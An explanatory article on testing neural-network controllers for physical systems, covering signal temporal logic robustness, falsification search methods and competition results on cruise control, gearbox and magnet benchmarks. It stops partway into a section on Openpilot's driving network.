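# Falsification testing and internal inspection for finding failures in learned controllers

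## What is a learned controller, and what counts as a failure?

A learned controller is a neural network whose outputs steer a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm. Engineers design conventional controllers by analysing the machine, whereas a learned controller is trained, usually by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning the network improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, and in imitation learning it copies the recorded actions of a human operator or an older controller. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues write in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) that such networks can handle inputs as large as camera images and difficult machines such as soft robots and dexterous robot hands, but that neither kind of training generally guarantees that the network will always behave as intended.

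Researchers use two main methods to find unsafe behaviour that remains after training. In falsification, they run the whole system, usually in simulation, and search for circumstances in which it breaks a written requirement. In internal inspection, they examine the numbers inside the network.

### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control should keep a car at the speed the driver has set, unless the car ahead is too close, in which case the car should drop back. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) replaced the conventional controller in a standard model of this system with networks trained by reinforcement learning. The reward rose as the car approached the set speed and fell when the gap shrank below the safe distance.

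The system has the four parts that Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, give as typical: sensors, a controller, actuators and a plant. Sensors measure the speeds and the gap. The network turns the measurements into a single number, an acceleration command, and the actuators (throttle and brakes) apply it. The plant, which is the physical system under control or its simulated model, then moves to a new state, and the sensors measure that. In symbols:

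x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t))

Here x is the state, u the command, π the network, f the plant and w the outside input, which for cruise control is the acceleration of the car ahead. With a step of 0.1 seconds, a 50-second run repeats this loop 500 times.

*OVERT* (2021) describes the cruise-control plant by the position, speed and acceleration of each of the two cars. The acceleration a of the following car changes at the rate −2a + 2u − 2μv², where v is its speed and μ a small friction factor. The first two terms move the acceleration towards the commanded value u with a lag of about half a second, so a braking command given when the gap is already at its limit comes too late. The network can be tiny. The cruise controller in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) has two layers of 20 neurons.

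This arrangement is a closed loop, because each action changes the plant and the plant's new state is the controller's next input. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of driving benchmarks, describes how every scene a driver meets follows from the driver's earlier actions, including errors. A controller therefore partly determines its own inputs, and a fixed set of recorded examples cannot reproduce this effect.

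### Wrong outputs and system failures

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) distinguishes model-level testing, which compares a network's predictions with the right answers on stored data, from system-level testing, which checks how the vehicle behaves with the network controlling it. A wrong output is a possible cause of failure, but the failure itself is a system-level event in which the car leaves the road, hits something, or comes within the minimum gap.

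Many wrong outputs do no harm. If the cruise network brakes too gently at one step, the gap shrinks slightly more than it should, but the next measurement shows the smaller gap and the network can brake harder a tenth of a second later. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives examples from a simulated emergency-braking system that uses radar for the nearest 30 metres in front of the car and an image classifier to detect obstacles farther away. At a starting speed of 25 miles per hour, a picture in which the classifier missed a stationary car 40 metres ahead led to a collision, but a miss at 45 metres did no harm. A miss at about 5 metres could have no effect, because the system does not use the classifier at that range.

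A network can also pass on stored images and then fail in closed loop, which is more worrying. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three publicly available networks that turn camera images into steering angles. They tested each network in 90 simulated scenarios, once on stored images and once in closed loop. A network passed on stored images if its average error stayed below 2.5°, and in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two results differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed on stored images but the car drifted too far in closed loop. In one of these, the steering error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre because small errors accumulated.

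These controllers were weak, failing the closed-loop test in at least 80% of scenarios, so we can infer little about modern driving systems from the percentages. But the mechanism is general. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the two tests score the network on different states. Stored data contain the situations an expert driver got into, while in closed loop the network faces situations that result from its own actions. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action may be worse.

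*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) examines controllers trained by imitation on stable plants, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, with experts whose actions vary smoothly with the state. It proves that on some of these tasks, every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in operation that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. In a simulation of one such task, sending no commands at all ended up with smaller errors than any of the learned policies. This is a worst case, on a plant designed to produce it. The paper also proves that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the accumulation of errors, and in its experiments errors accumulated less with networks that output several actions at a time.

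How well output errors predict failures also depends on which errors one counts. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems that were scored both on recorded data and in closed-loop simulation. For seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score. A perfect predictor would reach −1, and with only seven systems −0.36 is indistinguishable from chance. A different score, which checks the planned path for collisions, road departures and lack of progress, reached 0.90 out of 1 across eight systems. It still ranked one very cautious planner third, although that planner came fifth in closed loop, where slow driving loses points. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays add up: a planner that is slightly slow over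 four seconds loses almost nothing on recorded data, but over a whole route it misses a green light, waits out the red and runs out of time.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella replicated the steering study in 2023 and extended it to a radio-controlled vehicle. They found that network-level failures do correspond to system-level ones when one examines the stretch just before the failure, compares similar-looking images and has accurate labels. So the errors that matter may be visible in the network's outputs after all, but hidden by averaging over the run. However, somebody has to find the failure first to know which stretch to examine.

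### Requirements over time

If failure is judged over a whole run, testers need a specification, which is an exact statement of what the run must do. The usual language for specifications is signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses requirements on real-valued signals over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, such as "the gap is at least 5 metres". Logical operators combine these statements, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. "Always" means that a statement holds at every moment in a given interval, and "eventually" means that it holds at at least one moment in the interval. Both are derived from a more general operator, "until".

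STL also grades runs. Its robustness is a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and whose size gives the margin. (The word has nothing to do here with resistance to attack.) Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard definition, which builds the number from minima and maxima:

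| Formula | Meaning | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the quantity h is at least zero | the value of h at t |
| not φ | φ does not hold | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two |
| always φ, from a to b | φ holds throughout the window | the minimum of φ's robustness between t+a and t+b |
| eventually φ, from a to b | φ holds at some moment in the window | the maximum of φ's robustness between t+a and t+b |
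| φ until ψ, from a to b | ψ comes true in the window, and φ holds up to then | for each moment in the window, the smaller of ψ's robustness then and φ's lowest robustness so far; take the maximum of these |

Suppose the cruise control must always keep a gap of at least 5 metres during a 50-second run. "Always" takes the minimum of the gap minus 5 over the run, so the run's robustness is its smallest gap minus 5. In an invented example, three runs with smallest gaps of 7.0, 5.2 and 4.8 metres have robustness 2.0, 0.2 and −0.2. The third run violates the requirement. A pass-or-fail verdict would not distinguish the first two, but robustness identifies the second as a near miss, and a search can use that information.

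Robustness depends on the time window as well as the threshold. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at first and none later, the speed peaks at 119.6 inside the window, so the robustness is about 0.4, even though the car passes 120 shortly after the window closes. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, and the robustness is about −0.2. Robustness can also be used to compare the braking cases of Dreossi and colleagues, who required the distance to the obstacle to always stay positive. It was −24.60 for the harmful miss at 40 metres and 7.67 for the harmless one at 45 metres.

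Temporal operators can nest, as when "eventually" appears inside "always". For example, Song and colleagues require that, at every moment of a 50-second run, if their cruise control lets the gap fall below the safe distance plus 0.2 metres, the gap must recover within one second. The robustness of this requirement is the worst, over the run, of the best margins within each one-second window. They also require the car to reach a speed of at least 1 within the 50 seconds, because otherwise a controller could satisfy every rule about gaps by never moving.

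A specification covers only what somebody thought to write into it. Taking the minimum over a run also discards information, so a run that dips to 4.8 metres for a tenth of a second has the same robustness as one that stays at 4.8 metres for half a minute. When "and" joins a requirement on a gap in metres to one on a speed in metres per second, the robustness is the smaller number, whatever its unit. But a requirement on the whole system, such as that the car not hit anything, avoids the harder problem of formally defining correctness for a network that interprets images. Dreossi and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition.

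### Falsification and internal inspection

Falsification is the search for an input that makes robustness negative. That input and the run it produces form a counterexample. For the cruise control, the input is the acceleration of the car ahead over 50 seconds. Testers reduce this curve to a few numbers, such as its values at evenly spaced moments, and interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe their car's throttle with seven such values and its brake with three, so the search has ten dimensions. A search algorithm proposes values, a simulator produces the run, and a monitor computes the robustness. The cycle repeats until robustness drops below zero or the budget runs out.

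The images a camera-driven controller receives depend on where the car goes, so a tester cannot choose them independently of its path. Elimelech and colleagues instead search over descriptions of the surroundings, and the simulator generates the images as the car moves.

A falsifier needs a simulator and a specification but no knowledge of the network. It produces a run that engineers can replay. However, the run doesn't show why the network acted as it did, and it is only as believable as the simulator.

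Internal inspection looks for failures or their causes in the network's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, or in its activations, which are the values its neurons compute for a given input. It requires access to the network and a way to interpret these numbers, and interpreting them is harder than getting access. The cruise controller with two layers of 20 neurons produces 40 unlabeled activations at each step, or 20,000 over a 50-second run at ten steps a second. Researchers interpret activations with tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one quantity from the activations, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a sum of features that a person can sometimes name.

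Inspection can use recorded inputs and needs no simulator or STL formula, but its findings concern only the network. If the cruise network's activations barely differed between a braking lead car and a coasting one, that would be a reason for concern, but whether the gap between the cars ever closed would still depend on the plant, the sensors and the following 499 steps.

Methods are usually classed by how much access they have to the system's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. Shi and colleagues describe falsification as typically black-box, with the internals of both plant and controller unknown. Grey-box methods use some internal information, as Dreossi and colleagues do when they analyse the image classifier separately from the rest of the braking system. White-box methods use the full network, though Elimelech and colleagues apply the term to methods with access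 to the plant's equations. They are referring to verification, which tries to prove that no input in a stated set violates the requirement. *OVERT* and *Reachable Set Estimation* both attempt such proofs for cruise control.

The two approaches developed in separate research communities. Falsification comes from testing hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, as a car with an automatic gearbox does. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic published the founding paper on STL in 2004, and two widely used falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, followed in 2010 and 2011, when the controllers under test were mostly conventional. Inspection draws on two lines of work that accelerated around 2017. One tests neural networks as software. DeepXplore, a white-box method from that year, measured the quality of tests by how many of a network's neurons they activated. The other is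 interpretability, the study of what a network's internal values represent, which developed largely on image classifiers and language models before researchers applied it to controllers. Dreossi and colleagues, whose braking study is also from 2017, believed theirs was the first method to falsify temporal-logic requirements on a closed loop containing a neural network. They named DeepXplore as the closest existing work and suggested combining the two might be worthwhile.

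## How does a falsifier search for a violating input?

A falsifier searches for a violating input by trying to minimise robustness. It proposes an input, simulates the system and computes the robustness, repeating these steps until the value is negative or the budget runs out. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the standard procedure, in which the falsifier uses all earlier inputs and their robustness values to choose the next input. Falsifiers differ mainly in how they use this information.

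### From a signal to ten numbers

The simulated car with a speed limit of 120 during the first 20 seconds comes from the automatic-transmission benchmark, a standard test problem for falsifiers. The car starts at rest and runs for 50 seconds. Its inputs are a throttle between 0 and 100 and a brake between 0 and 325, and in principle each could take any value in its range at any moment. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reduce these signals to ten numbers, called control points. Seven give the throttle at 0, 8.3, 16.7, 25, 33.3, 41.7 and 50 seconds, and three give the brake at 0, 25 and 50 seconds. A smooth curve sets the values between those times.

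The near miss peaked at 119.6, with the first three throttle values at 100 and the other seven numbers at 0. The throttle starts to fall after 16.7 seconds, so the car is no longer at full power when the 20-second window ends. The counterexample reached 120.2, with all seven throttle values at 100.

Even full throttle with no braking breaks the limit by only 0.2, so the counterexamples must lie in a small corner of the ten-dimensional space. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper confidence bound of about 0.07% for the violating share of the space, obtained with Part-X, a tool that divides the input space into regions and classifies them. Uniform random sampling found no counterexample in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each.

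The choice of control points also affects which failures a search can find. AT51, another requirement on the same car, is that the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When entrants could choose the shape of the input signals, random sampling found a violation of AT51 in one run out of ten, after 923 simulations. When the rules prescribed step-shaped signals that change at most once every five seconds, it found a violation in all ten runs, after 20.5 simulations on average. Sudden throttle changes probably cause quick gear changes that a smooth curve does not.

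### A rough landscape

Robustness is like the height of a landscape over the space of inputs, and the falsifier searches for a point below zero. The minima and maxima in the definition of robustness make this landscape rough. For the speed limit, only the fastest moment in the window counts, so changing the input to slow the car at 12 seconds has no effect on robustness if the peak speed at 20 seconds stays the same. When the peak jumps from one moment to another, the slope changes abruptly. The landscape can also have many valleys, and a search that only goes downhill may get stuck in one whose floor is above zero.

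Requirements on gears also produce plateaus. The gear is a whole number, so the robustness of AT51 stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the throttle varies, and there is no slope to follow. For these reasons, most falsifiers use optimisation methods that need only robustness values, not derivatives.

A further difficulty arises when a formula combines signals on different scales. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini call this the scale problem. Their example is a rule that whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the speed must be above 20. The rule holds at a given moment if the rpm is low enough or the speed is high enough, and "or" takes the larger of two robustness values:

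robustness = minimum over time of max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

If the engine runs at 3,000 rpm and the speed is 60, the two terms are 1,000 and 40, so the result is 1,000. If the speed drops to 25, the second term falls to 5, but the result is still 1,000. Lowering the speed doesn't change the result until the engine is within a few dozen rpm of the threshold. Until then, the search can lower the result only by raising the rpm, which in a car will often raise the speed too and so make a violation less likely. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would turn the 4,000 threshold into 240,000 and make the masking worse, although neither the car nor the rule would have changed. The problem matters in practice because, according to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial specifications have this form, in which a trigger must lead to a countermeasure.

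Their remedy avoids comparing the two terms by treating the choice between them as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the algorithm picks one term and tries to lower it. The reward is the resulting drop, scaled by that term's own earlier values so that the unit cancels out. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to this method. ForeSee, a later tool, extends the approach to larger formulas by choosing which parts to measure numerically and treating the rest as true or false.

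### Simulated annealing, Bayesian optimisation and tree search

Simulated annealing gets out of valleys by sometimes accepting a worse input. From the current input, with robustness ρ, it tries a nearby one with robustness ρ′. If ρ′ is lower, the search moves there. If ρ′ is higher, the search still moves there with probability

exp(−(ρ′ − ρ)/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. At T = 2, a step that raises robustness by 2 has a 37% chance of acceptance. At T = 0.2 the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The search therefore wanders at first and later settles into the best valley it has found. The formula also shows another effect of scale, since a temperature that suits differences in speed is far too low for differences in rpm.

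ATheNA, a tool that uses simulated annealing, combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes by hand. For the speed limit, the hand-written score rewards high throttle in the first 17 seconds and low braking in the first 25, which comes close to describing a violating input. ATheNA still failed to find a violation in all ten runs of 1,500 simulations. Perhaps its random steps rarely brought all the relevant values close enough to their limits at the same time.

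Bayesian optimisation makes more use of each simulation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every untested input, the model gives a predicted robustness μ and an uncertainty σ. One common rule is to simulate the input with the lowest value of μ − κσ, where κ sets the weight of uncertainty. With κ = 1, an input with a prediction of 8 and an uncertainty of 6 scores 2, so it is chosen over one with a prediction of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, which scores 4. The rule therefore favours inputs with low predicted robustness or high uncertainty.

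A Gaussian process usually assumes that similar inputs have similar robustness, which fails where robustness changes abruptly. Part-X reduces this problem by fitting separate models to different regions. *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) describes Moonlight, a tool that also runs several local models and uses a bandit rule to divide the simulations among them.

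Tree search makes exploration more systematic. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) divides the run into time segments and the range of each input into regions. For example, five segments and a throttle range split into thirds give 3⁵ = 243 coarse plans, such as "high, high, low, low, middle". Each branch of the tree fixes the region for one more segment. When the algorithm adds a branch, an ordinary optimiser chooses exact values within the fixed regions, and values from anywhere in the input's range for the remaining segments. The branch's score is the lowest robustness the optimiser finds. Branches with low scores get more simulations, but the selection rule also gives a bonus to branches with few visits, so the search eventually returns to neglected plans.

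### Searching a cheap model instead

A falsifier can search a surrogate, which is a model that is fitted to the system and takes little compute to run. The falsifier simulates the real system a few times, fits the surrogate to the results, finds an input that violates the requirement on the surrogate, and tries that input on the real system. If the real system meets the requirement, the falsifier uses the new data to improve the surrogate and repeats the cycle. ARIsTEO, which is intended for systems whose simulations take hours, starts from a single simulation. Its surrogate is a linear formula that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs.

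A surrogate takes little compute to run, and it can also have a form that allows a better kind of search. FReaK uses a Koopman model, which describes a nonlinear system by extra quantities whose changes are approximately linear. For example, suppose x halves at every step and the next y is 0.9y + x². The x² term makes this system nonlinear. Adding the quantity z = x² makes the rules linear, because z shrinks to a quarter of its value at every step and the next y is 0.9y + z. FReaK uses up to 20 such quantities and fits the linear rules to simulated runs.

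FReaK can then compute an enclosure of the states that the linear model can reach under all allowed inputs. The minima and maxima in the STL formula become constraints with integer variables, which gives a mixed-integer linear program that good solvers exist for. The solver looks for the run with the lowest robustness among everything the model can reach, without having to search the rough robustness landscape by trial and error. Because the linear model may be inaccurate, FReaK checks the run on the real simulator and refits the model if the run is safe.

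Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, offer two other surrogates in their tool FlexiFal. One is a decision tree, which predicts robustness by checking a series of conditions, such as whether the throttle at 10 seconds is above 90. The conditions that lead to a negative prediction define a range for each control point, and the tool searches those ranges for a counterexample. If no prediction is negative, it searches the ranges that lead to the prediction closest to zero.

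The other surrogate is a neural network that predicts the system's state at any time from the starting state and the control points. Unlike with a black-box simulator, FlexiFal can compute the network's gradients, so it can use adversarial attacks, which find small input changes that make a network give a wrong output. When an attack produces a false alarm, the tool excludes that input and tries again. Building this surrogate takes many simulations, which the simulation counts in the tool's 2024 competition results exclude.

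Shi and colleagues' tool, Synthify, replaces only the controller with a simpler program. None of the other methods described here looks inside the network, although some falsifiers do.

### The 2025 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify hybrid systems. In its 2025 falsification category, seven tools attempted each requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. Entrants ran their tools on their own machines and submitted the inputs they found. The organisers re-simulated most of these inputs to confirm the violations.

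Only four of the 21 requirements discussed here involve a neural controller. Three concern a network that holds a magnet at a commanded height:

- NN requires the magnet to settle after the command changes. Whenever its error exceeds a tolerance, then within two seconds there must begin a full second in which the error stays inside it. The tolerance is 0.005 plus 3% of the commanded height.
- NN-beta raises the 3% to 4%, which makes violations rarer.
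- NNx restricts the command to between 1.95 and 2.05 and prescribes how the magnet must overshoot and then settle.

The fourth, SC, is a steam condenser with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a 35-second run, and the input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01.

The table shows the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs. The entrants chose the shape of the input signals. The last column gives the later results of LLM-Falsifier, which had at most 100 simulations per run. AT2 limits the engine's speed, AT6a limits the car's speed if the engine turns slowly, and CC5 concerns the distances between cars in a line of five.

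| Requirement | Random sampling | ATheNA (annealing) | ConBO-LS (Bayesian) | ForeSee (tree search) | FReaK (Koopman surrogate) | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (406.2) | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| AT2 | 10 (7.6) | 10 (220.7) | 10 (9.7) | 7 (135.6) | 10 (2.1) | 10 (1.0) |
| AT51, first gear | 1 (923.0) | 4 (340.2) | 0 | 10 (15.0) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| AT6a | 10 (74.4) | 10 (200.6) | 10 (187.4) | 10 (56.8) | 10 (7.4) | 10 (3.3) |
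| CC5 | 10 (28.5) | 10 (75.1) | 10 (42.3) | 10 (68.6) | 10 (48.2) | 10 (17.1) |
| NN | 10 (38.6) | 10 (321.9) | 10 (366.9) | 10 (115.1) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| NN-beta | not run | 0 | 0 | 8 (237.5) | 10 (30.9) | 0 |
| NNx | not run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) |
| SC | not run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

FReaK found a counterexample in every run on all 21 requirements, and on 20 of them it had the best result of the competing tools. It was the only tool to falsify the steam condenser. The other methods often did no better than random sampling. On AT2, random sampling needed fewer simulations than every tool except FReaK, and on CC5 it beat all the competing tools. Guided search is worth the extra effort mainly when violations are rare.

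Khandait and colleagues nevertheless declined to name a winner, because some entrants tuned their tools separately for each experiment, some attempted only part of the benchmark, and their input signals differed. ConBO-LS was also at a disadvantage because it shared one budget of 1,500 simulations across all of a model's requirements. The averages can mislead too, because they leave out failed runs. On AT6a, ARIsTEO averaged 24.4 simulations to random sampling's 74.4, but it failed in half its runs, while random sampling never failed.

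### A language model as the search algorithm

LLM-Falsifier, a tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a large language model to propose inputs. The prompt contains the STL formula and the name and allowed range of each control point, such as "throttle level at t=0.0s". For each of the ten most recent inputs, it also gives the robustness, samples of the resulting output signals, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness. For the near miss at the speed limit, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop continues.

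The main experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Against the best 2025 competition tool for each requirement, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of those 14, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in all ten runs. A language model can use the signal names to choose its first input, whereas a numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation. For the speed-limit requirement, an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote in its reasoning, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

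The researchers tested the value of this information by removing it. Given only numbered inputs and robustness values, the smaller model gpt-5-nano falsified the speed limit in nine of ten runs, after an average of 25.2 simulations. Given the names and the formula as well, it succeeded in all ten, after an average of 1.4. Output signals and critical times helped on harder requirements. On AT6b, a variant of AT6a, they raised the number of successful runs from nine to ten and cut the average from 50.7 simulations to 9.3. But more context did not always help, since on CC5 all ten runs succeeded with the bare prompt and only seven with the full prompt.

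LLM-Falsifier did much worse on neural controllers. It violated NN in one run out of ten, after 97 simulations, and never violated NN-beta or SC. However, it violated NNx on the first simulation in every run.

### What could explain the failures on neural controllers?

LLM-Falsifier's smaller simulation budget can't explain most of the gap between it and FReaK. LLM-Falsifier stopped at 100 simulations to limit the cost of the language model, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues warn that this may understate its success rate. But FReaK needed only 2.0, 30.9 and 45.1 simulations on average for NN, NN-beta and SC, so it would probably have succeeded in most runs with the same limit.

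On NN, LLM-Falsifier also did worse than random sampling. Random sampling needed 38.6 simulations on average, which implies a success rate of about 93% within 100 simulations if each input has the same chance of success. The comparison assumes that both searches used similar input signals, which is uncertain. LLM-Falsifier took its signal format from the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, and two other searches from that toolbox give conflicting evidence about how hard NN is in this format. ConBO-LS needed 366.9 simulations on average, while Part-X needed 15.2.

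A result from the 2026 competition suggests that a larger simulation budget helps. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes another falsifier based on a language model, GLLMPro, which used GPT-5 and up to 1,500 simulations. It found violations of both NN and NN-beta in all ten runs, after averages of 158.2 and 170.1 simulations. The medians were 113 and 160, so at least half the runs on each requirement would have failed with a limit of 100. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget, because GLLMPro also used a stronger model, a different prompt, and signals with only three constant segments. GLLMPro has no reported result for the steam condenser, and FReaK did not enter that year.

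Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest that their method works best when names reveal cause and effect, which fits most of the results. A driver can guess how to break a speed limit, but common sense is little help in finding a sequence of commanded heights that will keep a magnet from settling, because that depends on what the network learned. FReaK needs no such knowledge because it fits a model of the whole closed loop to data. This explanation of the difference is an inference, as neither team tested it directly.

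AT51, which is not a neural benchmark, gives some support for this. Its signals have meaningful names, but a falsifier cannot tell from them which throttle changes will make the gearbox violate the requirement, and the plateaus in robustness give little guidance. LLM-Falsifier failed in all ten runs. GLLMPro succeeded with step-shaped signals, but it needed 36.4 simulations on average, compared with 20.5 for random sampling with the same kind of signals.

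An understanding of the physics cannot explain the success on NNx. Gpt-5-nano found a violating input on its first attempt in every run, even with the bare prompt, which contained neither names nor the formula. A simple first guess, such as a constant command, may happen to violate the requirement. If so, the success on NNx is weak evidence of how well language models search for failures in neural controllers.

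## How often does falsification find failures in neural controllers and driving systems?

The success rate of falsification on learned controllers ranges from 0 to 100%, depending on the controller, the search algorithm and the exact requirement. Much of the evidence comes from Song and colleagues' benchmark of nine simulated industrial systems. They ran four search algorithms on 23 learned controllers and found failures in 11.

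### Nine industrial systems

The systems are adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, automatic parking, rocket landing, engine fuel control, a chemical reactor, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each came with a conventional controller. Song and colleagues trained replacements with several reinforcement-learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). They then searched for violations of each system's hard safety requirement. For example, the fuel controller must keep the ratio of air to fuel within 20% of its target throughout a 30-second run, for any allowed pedal angle and engine speed.

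Two of the searches come from Breach and two from S-TaLiRo. Breach's Nelder-Mead search keeps a small group of inputs and repeatedly replaces the worst one with a point on the far side of the others. Its CMA-ES search draws inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts and reshapes towards the best results. S-TaLiRo's searches are simulated annealing and SOAR, a stochastic search that restarts as it runs. Each search had 30 attempts at each controller, with at most 300 simulations per attempt. The table shows the number of successful attempts, and dividing that number by 30 gives the falsification rate.

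| Learned controller | Nelder-Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, A2C | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
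| Lane keeping, SAC | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Parking, DDPG and TD3 (each) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rocket landing, DDPG | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The other 12 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the PPO fuel controller, Nelder-Mead found a failure every time, after an average of 6.8 simulations. CMA-ES did so 10 times. Annealing and SOAR never found a failure, even with a combined budget of 18,000 simulations.

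Both Breach searches did better here than both S-TaLiRo searches. On the conventional fuel controller, however, the Breach searches failed in every attempt, while annealing succeeded 9 times and SOAR 11. The difference may therefore come partly from the tools, for example from how they build input signals, as well as from the search algorithms. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

The parking controllers failed on the first simulation in every attempt, so their 100% rates are no credit to the algorithms.

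### Controllers that no search could break

The 12 unbroken controllers are every learned controller for the chemical reactor, steam condenser, wind turbine and water tank, plus the DDPG versions for fuel control and lane keeping. The same searches broke eight of the nine conventional controllers (all but the one for parking), so the learned controllers look safer on this measure.

Song and colleagues mainly concluded instead that existing falsification methods are not effective enough on learned controllers. But in *RQ2*, a page on the study's website, they also treat the failed searches on the chemical reactor as some evidence that its learned controllers are good. The data fit both readings, because a search finds nothing if there are no violations or if it misses them.

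The DDPG cruise controller shows how easily a search can miss failures. Only two of the 120 attempts on it found one. If each attempt on another controller also had a 1-in-60 chance of finding a failure, all 120 would miss about 13% of the time, and that controller would be counted among those with no failures found.

A small change in the requirement can also affect how often falsification succeeds. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) ran S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing on models from Song and colleagues' benchmark, again with 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations. In the original study, annealing never found a violation in a learned steam-condenser controller. Yusuf and Gaaloul found violations in four of these controllers, in 24 to 29 of the 30 attempts. The original requirement allowed the pressure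 to be up to 0.5 above or below its target during the last five seconds, while the ARCH-COMP requirement they used allowed half that deviation. The stricter requirement probably explains most of the difference, although the networks and input ranges may not have been identical.

The learned condenser controllers were still harder to falsify than the conventional one. S-TaLiRo took 0.2 seconds on average to find a violation in the conventional controller, and between 59 and 86 seconds in the learned ones.

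Song and colleagues also combined controllers, and their results show how much a failure can depend on the whole control loop. One version of the fuel system took its command at random from either the conventional controller or a learned one. No search found a violation when the choice changed every 0.1 seconds, but when it changed once a second, Nelder-Mead succeeded in 29 attempts and CMA-ES in all 30. Song and colleagues attribute such failures to inconsistent control logic.

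### Mosaic: learning a simplified model first

In 2023, members of the same group published Mosaic, a tool meant to make the search more systematic. It builds an abstract model, a much simplified description of how the controlled system behaves. It uses this model to pick out suspicious regions, then runs an ordinary optimiser inside them.

Mosaic's developers compared it with random sampling, Breach, and a version of Mosaic that explores at random on 16 falsification problems, with 30 attempts each. They ranked the methods by number of successes, with ties broken by number of simulations. Mosaic came first on 13 problems, and on nine of these it had more successes than any other method. Random sampling did worst overall. On some problems the version with random exploration beat the full tool, perhaps because the full tool spends more of its budget looking for suspicious regions.

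Yusuf and Gaaloul object that the comparison leaves out S-TaLiRo. The omission may not matter much for learned controllers, because in Song and colleagues' results, neither S-TaLiRo search had more successes than the better Breach search on any of the 23.

### Openpilot's driving network

Openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, and by 2022 it supported more than 150 car models. Its main network, supercombo, receives two consecutive camera images and three other inputs. It outputs 6,472 numbers, including those for the lane lines, the positions of cars ahead and a path to follow.

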